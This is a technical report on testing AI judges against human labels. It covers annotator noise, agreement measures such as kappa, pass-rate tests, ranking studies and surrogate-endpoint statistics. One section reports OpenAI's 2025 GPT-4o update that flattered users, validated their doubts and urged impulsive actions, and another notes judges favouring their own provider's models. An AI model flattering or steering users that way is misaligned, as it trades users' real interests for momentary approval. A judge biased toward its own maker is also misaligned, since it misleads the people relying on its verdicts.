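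Noise in the human labels does not explain every disagreement between a judge and human annotators. The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave nearly identical ratings, with an average correlation of 0.967, so a judge that disagreed with them was probably wrong. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item. The judge's yes-or-no verdict matched theirs 93% of the time on the items where all five agreed, about a quarter of the total, and less often where they were divided.

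The number of human votes a company needs depends on what it wants to claim. To estimate a win rate, it can collect one vote on each of many messages, because random errors largely cancel in the average. To check verdicts on single replies, it needs several votes per reply, possibly more than a simple calculation would give. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for one toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 when the model included separate groups of raters working on separate batches.

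The formula above treats every minority vote as a mistake. But if 60% of customers like a short reply and 40% like a detailed one, collecting more votes will only measure the split more precisely. Replacing the votes with one "correct" label would make a 60% preference look unanimous, so a company should keep the individual votes.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes the division is within one person, who finds two answers reasonable but has to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. The usual validation procedure hides it because raters must select one option, the researcher combines their selections into a single gold label per item, and the judge that matches the most gold labels is rated best.

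Suppose raters must choose one label for a reply, and 40% choose "rude" while 60% choose "not rude". If each rater would accept only the label they chose, 40% of people think the reply could reasonably be called rude. But if 30% of the raters who chose "not rude" would also have accepted "rude", the share is 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58%. A company that blocks any reply that at least half of people think could reasonably be called rude would send this one in the first case and block it in the second, even though the forced choices are the same.

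When unsure, a judge may tend to choose "not rude" while people tend to choose "rude", so the two disagree on the forced question even though they find the same answers acceptable. Matching forced choices can also hide different views of what is acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues found that these differences can change which judge ranks best. Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, the usual procedure selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by their alternative.

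The alternative is to ask people and the judge for every rating they consider reasonable, which the preprint *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) calls a response set. For each option, evaluators then compare the share of people who include it with the share of the judge's repeated answers that include it, and average the squared differences. To avoid collecting response sets for every item, teams that already have forced choices can collect both kinds of answer on a small subset, learn how people turn a response set into a single choice, and use that to adjust the rest. In the preprint, a subset of 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as complete information.

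One weakness is that the existing datasets contained no human response sets, so the researchers had to assume how often people would accept the option they had rejected. They varied that rate over the range measured in the judges, so the 31% is a worst case within plausible assumptions. When the assumed rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the full distributions of forced choices with a suitable measure did nearly as well as comparing response sets. Counting matches with the gold label did worse even at these low rates.

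For pairwise preference, the simplest remedy Guerdan and colleagues propose is a clearly defined "tie" option. The definition matters because judges and people use ties differently. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, annotators chose a tie in 22% of their ratings, while the two judges chose one for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. The instructions should specify whether a tie means "I see no difference" or "each is better in its own way", since a company would respond differently to the two.

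### Labels that record no settled preference

So far this report has treated human labels as the standard, even when they are noisy. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether they should always be the standard in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains models on human preference labels. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The paper argues that some labels in AI datasets arise in the same way.

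One annotator scored the same exchange, a user writing "Hello" and the AI returning the greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests about sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed mainly in wording. When the same person rated two requests with equivalent meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases and by 15 or less in 70.8%.

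Such errors do not necessarily cancel out. Less consistent annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers also have not shown that filtering out such annotators leads to better-trained systems.

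Ghafouri and colleagues argue that careless annotators don't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with wording and content. They add that even a better statistical model of noise would still assume an underlying preference, which a score for "Hello" may not reflect. They concede that choices between two concrete responses, one clearly better, probably do reflect stable preferences, and that the problem is worst for abstract or value-laden questions. Much of their evidence comes from scores on a 100-point scale, which are harder for a rater to give than a choice between two replies.

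A company should test the labels before testing the judge. It can show some customers the same pair again after a few days, swap the order of the replies and rephrase the question. If people often reverse their choices, high agreement between them and the judge may only mean that the judge shares their sensitivity to wording or order, and low agreement is weak evidence against the judge. Repetition won't catch a customer who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", because that customer answers consistently, but to a different question from the one the company meant to ask.

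### When users' approval misled OpenAI

Stable, sincere approval can also mislead. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in small live trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had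 responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

Here, users' approval was the surrogate and their longer-term interest was the true endpoint. As with torcetrapib, the surrogate did not reflect the harm. The evidence is much weaker in this case, because OpenAI published no figures on harm and offered its account of the causes only as an early assessment. Still, a judge that predicted users' approval perfectly would have recommended the same release.

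OpenAI kept using user feedback afterwards, but said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when trials with users looked good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Both commitments keep user preference as a target but no longer equate it with immediate approval.

For many products, the preferences of the people who use them are the right target. No one knows better than they do which summary layout is easier for them to read, or which tone they like in a reply about a lost card. The alternatives also have faults. Experts disagree, and a count of solved problems doesn't show whether the customer felt insulted. Preference becomes a poor target when people cannot see what matters at the moment they choose, or when a reply pleases them now but harms them later. In those cases, a company can inform people before they choose,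 ask them later, or add a second endpoint that the new version must not worsen.

The support assistant needs the first of these, because a customer who can't see the delivery record has no reason to mark down a polite reply with a wrong delivery date. The company's claim could now read: "If rewriting the assistant's instructions produces a judge effect of at least X points on messages about cards and deliveries, the new version has a higher win rate against the baseline replies. The win rate is measured among customers who can see the delivery record and don't know which version wrote the reply." The company has to estimate X from earlier rewrites that both the judge and such customers assessed.

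## Measure agreement with human labels and rankings

The simplest way to test an AI judge is to have it compare the same replies that people compared and count how often the verdicts match. A team can do this with a few hundred human labels. But a good result doesn't by itself justify adopting a new version, because two judges can agree with people equally often and still pick different winners.

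### Collecting the labels

The support company should draw its test messages at random from the traffic the judge will handle, and include replies from several versions of the assistant. Agreement measured on another task is a poor guide to agreement on this one. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level), was 0.84 on one instruction-following dataset and −0.24 on a dataset of conversation-safety ratings.

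The people who label the replies should not see the judge's verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4's judgment to annotators who had disagreed with it, and the annotators were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Labels given after seeing the verdict will therefore overstate how often the judge agrees with people. The judge should also not be told which version wrote which reply.

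The team should give the judge each pair twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. When Zheng and colleagues gave early judges pairs of similar answers from the same model, GPT-4 kept its verdict after the swap only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. People can be sensitive to order too, so they should see the replies in random order.

Running the judge several times on some of the pairs shows how noisy it is, but a stable judge can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small judges gave a response the same score in all three runs 97.3% and 92.3% of the time, but their scores correlated with human scores at only 0.275 and 0.340. Much stronger models can have the same problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students and three AI judges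 (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) rated a model's analyses of human rights cases. The judges were internally consistent but aligned only weakly with the students.

At least three people should label some of the pairs independently, so that the team can compare judge–human agreement with human–human agreement. A judge that matches individual human votes 80% of the time is poor if people match one another 95% of the time, but close to the best possible if they match only 70% of the time. With 100 pairs, a measured agreement of 80% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and with 400 pairs by about 4.

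### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Some of those matches are luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the judge and the person each kept their overall rate of choosing each option but ignored the replies. If both choose the new version half of the time, the expected chance agreement is 50%, and a raw agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. If both choose it 90% of the time, the expected chance agreement is 82%, and the same raw agreement gives a kappa of −0.11.

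Much of the early confidence in AI judges came from a raw agreement rate. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. For first answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

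Those percentages leave out ties, including every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. This removes more than a third of the judge–human comparisons. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts. GPT-4 still matches the human level, but "over 80%" describes only the pairs on which both sides had a clear preference.

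The six models also differed widely in quality, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. Two versions of one support assistant will usually be closely matched, so the company should expect agreement closer to 70%.

### Two judges with the same agreement

Raw agreement measures how often a judge errs, but not which version the errors favour. Suppose customers compare the new and old versions' replies to 1,000 messages. They prefer the new version on 450 and the old one on 550, so the company should keep the old version.

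Judge 1 agrees with customers on 800 messages. On 150 others it chooses the new version where customers chose the old, and on the remaining 50 it does the reverse. Judge 2 also agrees with customers on 800 messages, but it makes 100 errors in each direction.

| | Customers | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the new version | 450 | 450 + 150 − 50 = 550 | 450 + 100 − 100 = 450 |
| Raw agreement with customers | – | 80% | 80% |
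| Agreement expected by luck | – | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | – | 0.604 | 0.596 |
| Winner | Old version | New version | Old version |

Judge 1 picks the wrong winner, yet its kappa is slightly higher. Its result would not look doubtful either, because 55% of 1,000 comparisons is more than three standard errors above an even split. Running judge 1 on more messages would only make the company more confident in the wrong version.

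The judge's win rate for the new version differs from the human one by the share of comparisons where the judge wrongly favors the new version minus the share where it wrongly favors the other. With 80% agreement and a human win rate of 45%, the judge's win rate could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 65%. Agreement alone guarantees the right winner only if the disagreement rate is smaller than the gap between the human win rate and 50%. Here the gap is 5 percentage points, so agreement would have to exceed 95%, which a judge can't achieve against single votes when people agree with one another only about 80% of the time.

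A team that has the labels can count the errors in each direction. A judge that erred on a random 20% of these messages would make about 110 errors towards the new version and 90 away from it. It would report 47% for the new version, so the margin would shrink but the winner would still be correct. Judge 1's errors split 150 to 50, which is far more uneven than chance would produce.

### The alternative annotator test

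Neither raw agreement nor kappa has a natural pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) adds one to the comparison described earlier between the judge and a person removed from the panel.

1. At least three people label the same sample, usually 50 to 100 items. The team leaves one of them out; call her Ana.
2. For each item, the team computes the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as Ana.
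3. The judge's *advantage probability* over Ana is the fraction of items on which its share is at least as high as hers. Ana's advantage probability over the judge is the reverse. Ties count for both, so the two can add up to more than 1.
4. Because a judge is cheaper than a person, the team subtracts an allowance, ε, from Ana's probability. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. The judge beats Ana if its probability is significantly higher than her reduced one, according to a paired t-test.
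5. The team repeats this for each person, with a correction that keeps the expected share of false wins at or below 5%.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Whether a judge passes depends heavily on the allowance, ε. With ε at 0.2 and enough items, a judge with an advantage probability of 0.77 counts as beating an expert with 0.85. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε, almost all judges passed above 0.3 and almost all failed below 0.05. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a judge "passed" unless it also gives the allowance and the reason for choosing it.

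They applied the test to six models and ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the "over 80%" figure, where GPT-4o had an average advantage probability of 0.77 but beat none of the three experts. MT-Bench had only about two labels per item, so leaving out one expert usually left a single label for comparison. The failure may be partly due to having so few labels, and it doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the experts.

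It is easy to read too much into an advantage probability, because ties count in the judge's favour. The result given earlier for the judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* is an advantage probability, so it includes every case in which the judge only matched the removed person. The researchers could not use the full pass rule because each of their 288 annotators had rated only ten pairs, too few for a separate test of each person.

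Another problem is that a judge can pass because the labels are lopsided. In one set of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral passed on that criterion, and it was the only judge that gave top scores about as often as people did. A judge can also pass because the annotators were careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask teams to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

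Customers who each rate a few replies can't form the fixed group that this test needs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version without that requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and measures how well the three labels agree before and after. The judge passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

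Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, 35.3% of model-dataset pairs passed the test, and with each model's best prompt, 47.3% did. The dataset affected the result more than the model or the prompt did, and about 100 items were often enough. One image dataset had known correct answers, so they could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and all 36 less accurate ones failed.

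Such a test is hard to apply to preference labels. On most of the datasets in which people chose between AI outputs, human agreement was below 0.2 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa's. In simulations, a judge that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. If customers agree less than that, a pass means the judge is no worse than an arbitrary customer, whose vote carries little information.

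A model that passes with all annotators together can also fail with some groups of them. On a set of conversation-safety ratings, four models passed with all annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups.

Both tests count matches, as kappa does, and neither shows which version the mismatches favour, so Judge 1 could pass either. They also can't reveal an error that the judge shares with the people, such as overlooking a wrong delivery date that no one could check.

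### Rankings on Chatbot Arena

Many developers tolerate low agreement on single comparisons because they expect the errors to cancel when they rank whole systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this expectation in a preregistered study, with the hypotheses and analysis fixed before the results were collected. The study used 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, each with one vote from the user who had asked the question. Five AI judges then compared the same responses in both orders.

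The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of system pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a correlation of 0.89 means the judge reversed two pairs, 0.67 means six and 0.17 means fifteen.

They also looked at the 23 pairs of systems for which the votes showed a statistically significant winner. The last two columns give the number of these pairs for which the judge also found a significant winner, and the number for which it found the same winner as the voters.

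| Judge | Kappa with voters | Rank correlation | Winner found (of 23) | Same winner as voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

Han and Kim had predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median rank correlation above 0.8. The medians were 0.22 and 0.67, so agreement on single comparisons was low, as expected, but the rankings agreed less closely than predicted.

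The low kappas understate how well the judges agreed with voters when they named a winner. The study kept only votes for one of the two responses, so it counted a judge's ties (12% to 22% of its verdicts) as disagreements. If voters chose the left and right responses about equally often, a kappa of 0.30 implies that Flash-Lite agreed with the voter on roughly 70% of the comparisons for which it named a winner. For Luna, the figure would be about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

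A judge's errors on individual items can cancel out when its judgments are combined. Haiku and Flash-Lite each disagreed with individual voters very often, yet found the voters' winner in 22 of 23 cases. Raina and colleagues' judges gave ratings that matched the law students' only weakly, but their average ratings for comprehensiveness ranked three ways of prompting the model in the same order as the students' averages did. With only three prompts, though, two unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

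The errors did not cancel out for every judge, and using a more capable model did not ensure that they would. Opus and Sonnet matched the voters' ranking less well than the cheaper Haiku, partly because they favoured their own provider's systems. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but did not test this. Luna's poor result may also be due to running with reasoning turned off.

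A ranking of nine systems is a coarse measure. For every judge in Han and Kim's study, a judge with the same rates of ties and disagreement, but whose disagreements fell at random, could have produced the observed rank correlation. The correlation therefore cannot show whether a judge's errors are systematic. It is also weak evidence for choosing between two versions of one assistant, which are likely to differ far less than nine models from several companies.

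### A second judge as a check

Teams without human labels often check a judge's conclusion by asking a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested what this adds using the cheaper judges Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, each from a different company. When a single judge found a significant winner, that was also the voters' winner 80% of the time on average. This rose to 90% when two judges found the same winner.

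The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite made their one error on the same pair of systems, so neither could correct the other. When either of them had to confirm Luna's conclusions, seven of the eight that survived were right, but 15 of the 23 comparisons ended without a conclusion. A team without human labels can't tell which situation it is in, because two agreeing judges look the same in both. Nor did a larger panel solve the problem, since the majority of all five judges ranked the systems less accurately than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. (Han and Kim had planned for six judges and dropped one for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results.)

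Judges that agree with each other may share a bias. When Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. However, each comparison had only one vote, and good judges would all disagree with a voter who chose the response most people would reject. Much of the overlap was probably this kind of voter noise. The noise averages out when comparing whole systems, and there the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion across 23 pairs.

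The same uncertainty affects the Arena team's analysis of 1,460 comparisons, which Han and Kim cite. Even when all 12 judges chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. A company that wants to know whether its judges share a bias needs several human votes on each pair.

### How much agreement can justify

High agreement can be better evidence than the example of judges 1 and 2 suggests. If a judge's errors don't depend on which version wrote the reply, they shrink the measured difference between versions without changing the winner. Schultzberg reaches the same conclusion for a judge that is equally accurate on both versions' replies.

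A judge can also be less noisy than a voter. Suppose that most customers would prefer the new version's reply on 60% of messages, and that any one customer votes with the majority 67% of the time, the rate estimated earlier for judgments of persuasiveness. Single votes would favour the new version only 53.4% of the time (0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.33), and the company would need about 830 of them for that margin to be significant at the usual 5% level. A judge that always sided with the majority would favour the new version 60% of the time, so the company would need only about 92 verdicts. It would still have to convert the judge's 60% into the 53.4% it would get from customers.

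Han and Kim's best judges behaved somewhat like this. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of judge verdicts and of votes from the 23 comparisons in which voters had the widest margins. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reproduced the voters' overall winner at least 95% of the time on 22 of the 23. On eight of the comparisons, it took samples of 50 or 100 votes to reach the same rate. A few dozen verdicts from a judge known to be well aligned can therefore identify the overall winner more reliably than the same number of votes.

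It is hard to know whether the judge is well aligned. Even with up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet failed to reliably reach the voters' winner on 6 of the 23 comparisons, Opus on 8, and Luna on 16.

Some uses can tolerate this risk. Arena (2026), which runs the public leaderboard, now publishes automatic ratings for models while it waits for human votes to accumulate, so voters can still expose mistakes. But if the support company adopts a rewrite based only on the judge's ratings, its customers never compare the two versions. The company also measured the judge's agreement with humans on replies from earlier versions. If the rewrite makes replies more polite and the judge overrates politeness, the new errors will mostly favour the new version. A judge that behaved like judge 2 on the earlier replies would then behave like judge 1 on the rewrite.

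## Test whether the judge captures the whole effect of a change

The support company can test whether the judge captures the whole effect of a rewrite by having customers label replies from both the old and new versions, then checking whether the judge's verdicts account for all of the difference between the two sets of labels. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this kind of check for clinical trials.

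### Prentice's definition and criteria

*Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) defines a surrogate as a measure for which a test of no treatment effect is also a valid test of no treatment effect on the true endpoint. For the company, this means a rewrite should change the judge's verdicts if and only if it changes customers' verdicts. Prentice left effect size out of the definition because a purely qualitative requirement is easier to apply.

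Prentice then derived conditions that researchers can test on data. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four. If W is the version, S the judge's verdict, Y the customer's verdict and f a probability distribution, they are:

1. f(Y | W) ≠ f(Y): the change affects customers' verdicts.
2. f(S | W) ≠ f(S): the change affects the judge's verdicts.
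3. f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y): the judge's verdict helps to predict the customer's.
4. f(Y | S, W) = f(Y | S): among replies with the same judge verdict, customers' verdicts do not depend on which version wrote the reply.

The fourth condition is the Prentice criterion. Measures of agreement bear only on the third.

In the invented example, the judge prefers the old version's reply to the baseline on 52% of messages and the new version's on 58%, while customers prefer them on 50% and 53%. These figures satisfy the criterion if, for both versions, customers prefer the reply 74% of the time when the judge does and 24% of the time when it doesn't:

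old version: 0.52 × 74% + 0.48 × 24% = 50%

new version: 0.58 × 74% + 0.42 × 24% = 53%

More generally, if the judge always picks one side and the criterion holds,

human effect = (p₁ − p₀) × judge effect

where p₁ and p₀ are the two customer percentages. Here that gives 0.5 × 6 = 3 points. As long as p₁ is larger than p₀, the two effects must have the same sign, so the judge can't pick the wrong winner.

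Now suppose the new version is more polite but gives more wrong delivery dates, which the judge overlooks. Customers then prefer only 65% of the new replies that the judge prefers, instead of 74%. The judge effect is still +6, but the new version's human win rate falls to about 48%, so the human effect is −2.

If the judge can also declare a tie, the criterion no longer guarantees the right winner. In this second invented example, the judge's ties count as half a win for each side, while customers always choose one side.

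| Judge's verdict | Customers who prefer the reply (both versions) | Share of old replies | Share of new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the reply | 80% | 20% | 45% |
| Tie | 70% | 60% | 20% |
| Prefers the baseline | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| **Judge's win rate** | | 50% | 55% |
| **Customers' win rate** | | 62% | 57% |

The criterion holds exactly, because the same customer percentages apply to both versions. Yet the judge effect is +5 and the human effect is −5. The new version turned many ties into losses, and the judge's score understates how much this matters to customers because it counts a tie as only half a win. Prentice excluded cases in which such shifts cancel exactly, and Buyse and Molenberghs give an example of one. The company can fix this by counting a tie as about 0.83 of a win, because the customer percentage after a tie is 70%, five sixths of the way from 20% after a loss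 to 80% after a win.

Removing ties isn't always better, because a verdict with too few categories can hide differences. Prentice discusses cancer trials that record only whether a tumour disappeared completely. If one treatment shrinks more of the remaining tumours, patients with the same recorded result may have different chances of survival, and a scale with more categories might fix this. Similarly, a judge that reports only wins and losses treats a narrow win like a clear one. If the new version's wins are mostly narrow, customers may prefer its winning replies less often than the old version's.

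Like DeMets and colleagues, Prentice held that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

### The proportion of the effect explained

A surrogate may capture much of a treatment's effect without capturing all of it. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed measuring how much it captures:

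proportion explained = 1 − (leftover effect / total effect)

The total effect is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint. The leftover effect is the treatment's effect on that endpoint among patients with the same surrogate value. If the Prentice criterion holds, the leftover effect is zero and the proportion of the total effect explained by the surrogate is 1.

They applied this to a trial of the drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men with high cholesterol, who took the drug or a placebo for 7.4 years on average. Heart attacks or deaths from heart disease occurred in 6.9% of the drug group and 8.8% of the placebo group, a total effect of −0.261 on the log-odds scale. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year shrank the effect to −0.131, so cholesterol explained an estimated 50% of the benefit, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 591%.

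Buyse and Molenberghs had a similar problem with a trial of interferon in 190 patients who were losing their sight. They used vision loss at six months as a surrogate for more severe loss at one year. Patients with the six-month loss had almost 20 times the odds of the one-year loss, and the treatment had nearly the same effect on both. Even so, the estimated proportion explained was 45%, with an interval from −30% to 435%. With ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would still have run from 22% to 75%.

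The proportion explained can be negative or exceed 100%, despite its name. In the support example, a judge effect of +6 predicts a human effect of +3. The leftover effect is the difference between this prediction and the actual human effect, so the proportion explained is the predicted effect divided by the actual one. If the actual effect is +3, the proportion is 100%. If it is +1, because the rewrite also did some harm that the judge missed, the proportion is 300%, and if it is −2, the proportion is −150%. When the actual effect is close to zero, a small sampling error can change the ratio enormously.

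Freedman and colleagues calculate that the measure is reasonably precise only when the total effect is at least four times its standard error. Even then, a surrogate that explains the whole effect has at best a 92% chance of being shown to explain at least half of it, and a 25% chance of being shown to explain at least three quarters.

For a human effect of +3 points to be four standard errors from zero, the company would need almost 9,000 independent customer votes on each version, and by then it would already know which version customers prefer. Buyse and Molenberghs make the same point about medicine, where a surrogate would be unnecessary if the treatment's effect on the true endpoint were easy to measure precisely. The company would do better to leave out the ratio and report the leftover effect in percentage points with its confidence interval.

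### How to read a leftover effect

In the cholestyramine trial, the leftover effect was half the total effect but not statistically significant (P = 0.3). Freedman and colleagues concluded only that the data were consistent with the Prentice criterion, and they called this a weak form of validation. A smaller trial would have been even less likely to find a significant leftover effect, so if a team treats "not significant" as a pass, collecting less data makes it easier to pass.

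If the company has 1,000 customer votes on each version, the standard error of the leftover effect is about 1.9 points. A leftover effect of −3 points would cancel the rewrite's whole predicted benefit, but the usual 5% test would miss it about two times out of three.

It is safer to decide beforehand how large a harmful leftover effect would be acceptable and to require that the confidence interval exclude anything worse. If the limit is −3 points and the true leftover effect is zero, the company needs about 3,300 votes on each version for an 80% chance of passing. It should also check the leftover effect separately for the judge's wins and losses, because a positive effect in one group can hide a negative one in the other. Freedman and colleagues recommend checking for such differences first.

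A leftover effect in the change's favour may be harmless, because noise in the judge's verdicts can produce one even when the judge treats both versions alike. Suppose most customers prefer the reply to the baseline on 50% of messages with the old version and 60% with the new one. The judge identifies the majority's choice 80% of the time, whichever version wrote the reply. The judge effect is +6 points, smaller than the true +10. Among replies that the judge prefers, the majority agrees on 80% of the old version's and 86% of the new version's, so the Prentice criterion fails. Freedman and colleagues expected the same with cholesterol, which varies so much within a person that a single measurement would leave part of the drug's effect unexplained, even if cholesterol were the only cause.

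A negative leftover effect is more worrying, because it can turn a gain on the judge's scores into a loss for customers.

### Three routes to the surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, yet the treatment harms patients. *Criteria for surrogate end points*, which introduced the term, showed that this can happen even when a surrogate satisfies several published criteria. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2013) described three routes to the paradox, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates them as questions about a proposed surrogate.

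A change might do harm that the judge's score doesn't reflect. Suppose a change makes replies more thorough, which raises both the judge's score and people's ratings by 2 points. It also makes replies more flattering, which lowers people's ratings by 3 points but doesn't affect the judge's score. The judge's score would rise by 2 points even though people's ratings fell by 1 point overall.

judge effect = 2 + 0 = +2

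human effect = 2 − 3 = −1

The judge may have agreed with people very well on earlier versions if those versions differed mainly in thoroughness. Human labels on the new version would expose the problem, because people would rate its replies 3 points lower than old replies with the same judge score.

Any association between an AI judge's verdicts and people's verdicts comes from qualities of the reply, so the judge can mislead when a change separates qualities that used to occur together. Suppose the judge gives 1 point for length and nothing for accuracy, while people value accuracy at +3 and length at −1. In the old version, half of the replies are accurate and long, and the other half are inaccurate and short. The judge scores them 1 and 0, and people score them 2 and 0, so both prefer the accurate replies. A rewrite then makes the inaccurate replies long as well. The judge now gives those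 replies 1, and people give them −1. Across all replies, the rewrite raises the judge's average score by 0.5 and lowers people's average score by 0.5.

A change might raise the judge's score on requests where a higher score doesn't reflect human preference. Suppose that on 90% of requests the judge's score rises by 1 while people are indifferent, and on the other 10% the judge's score and the human score both fall by 2. The judge's average score then rises by 0.7, while the average human score falls by 0.2.

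judge effect = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = +0.7

human effect = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2

Here the judge gave a lower score to every reply that got worse. The error comes from averaging the scores, because many small gains that people don't care about outweigh a few losses that they do care about. If the 10% are messages about lost cards, the company can avoid the error by measuring separately how the judge's scores relate to human preferences for those messages. Separating requests by topic wouldn't help with flattery, which can appear in a reply to any request.

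A team can ask these three questions before it collects any labels, though the answers depend on its own judgment. The questions still matter after a judge passes statistical tests, because standard tests of a surrogate do not rule out the paradox, as *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes.

### Estimating a human effect from model outputs

Persson and colleagues worked out the two assumptions needed to estimate a treatment's effect on people from a model's outputs. Like their arithmetic for noisy answers, the theory covers judges as well as simulated participants, because the only data it requires are a model output and a human outcome for the same case.

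*Surrogacy* adds X to the Prentice criterion, where X is the known features of a case, such as the topic of a message. Among cases with the same X and the same model output S, the human outcome Y must have the same distribution in every arm. To estimate an average effect, it is enough for the average of Y among those cases to be the same in every arm.

*Comparability* means that, for a given X, the relation between S and Y is the same in the new data as in the human-labelled data the team learned it from. The labelled data must also include cases like the new ones.

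The team uses the labelled data to learn a calibration function,

μ(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s]

which gives the average human outcome for each combination of features and model output. Under both assumptions,

human effect = E[μ(X, S) | W = 1] − E[μ(X, S) | W = 0]

where the averages run over the new data. Surrogacy allows the team to use one function for both arms, and comparability allows it to apply that function to new data. In the example with ties, μ is 0.8 for a win, 0.7 for a tie and 0.2 for a loss. Averaging these values over each version's replies gives 62% and 57%, and so the correct human effect of −5. The judge's scores needn't resemble human scores, because μ converts one into the other.

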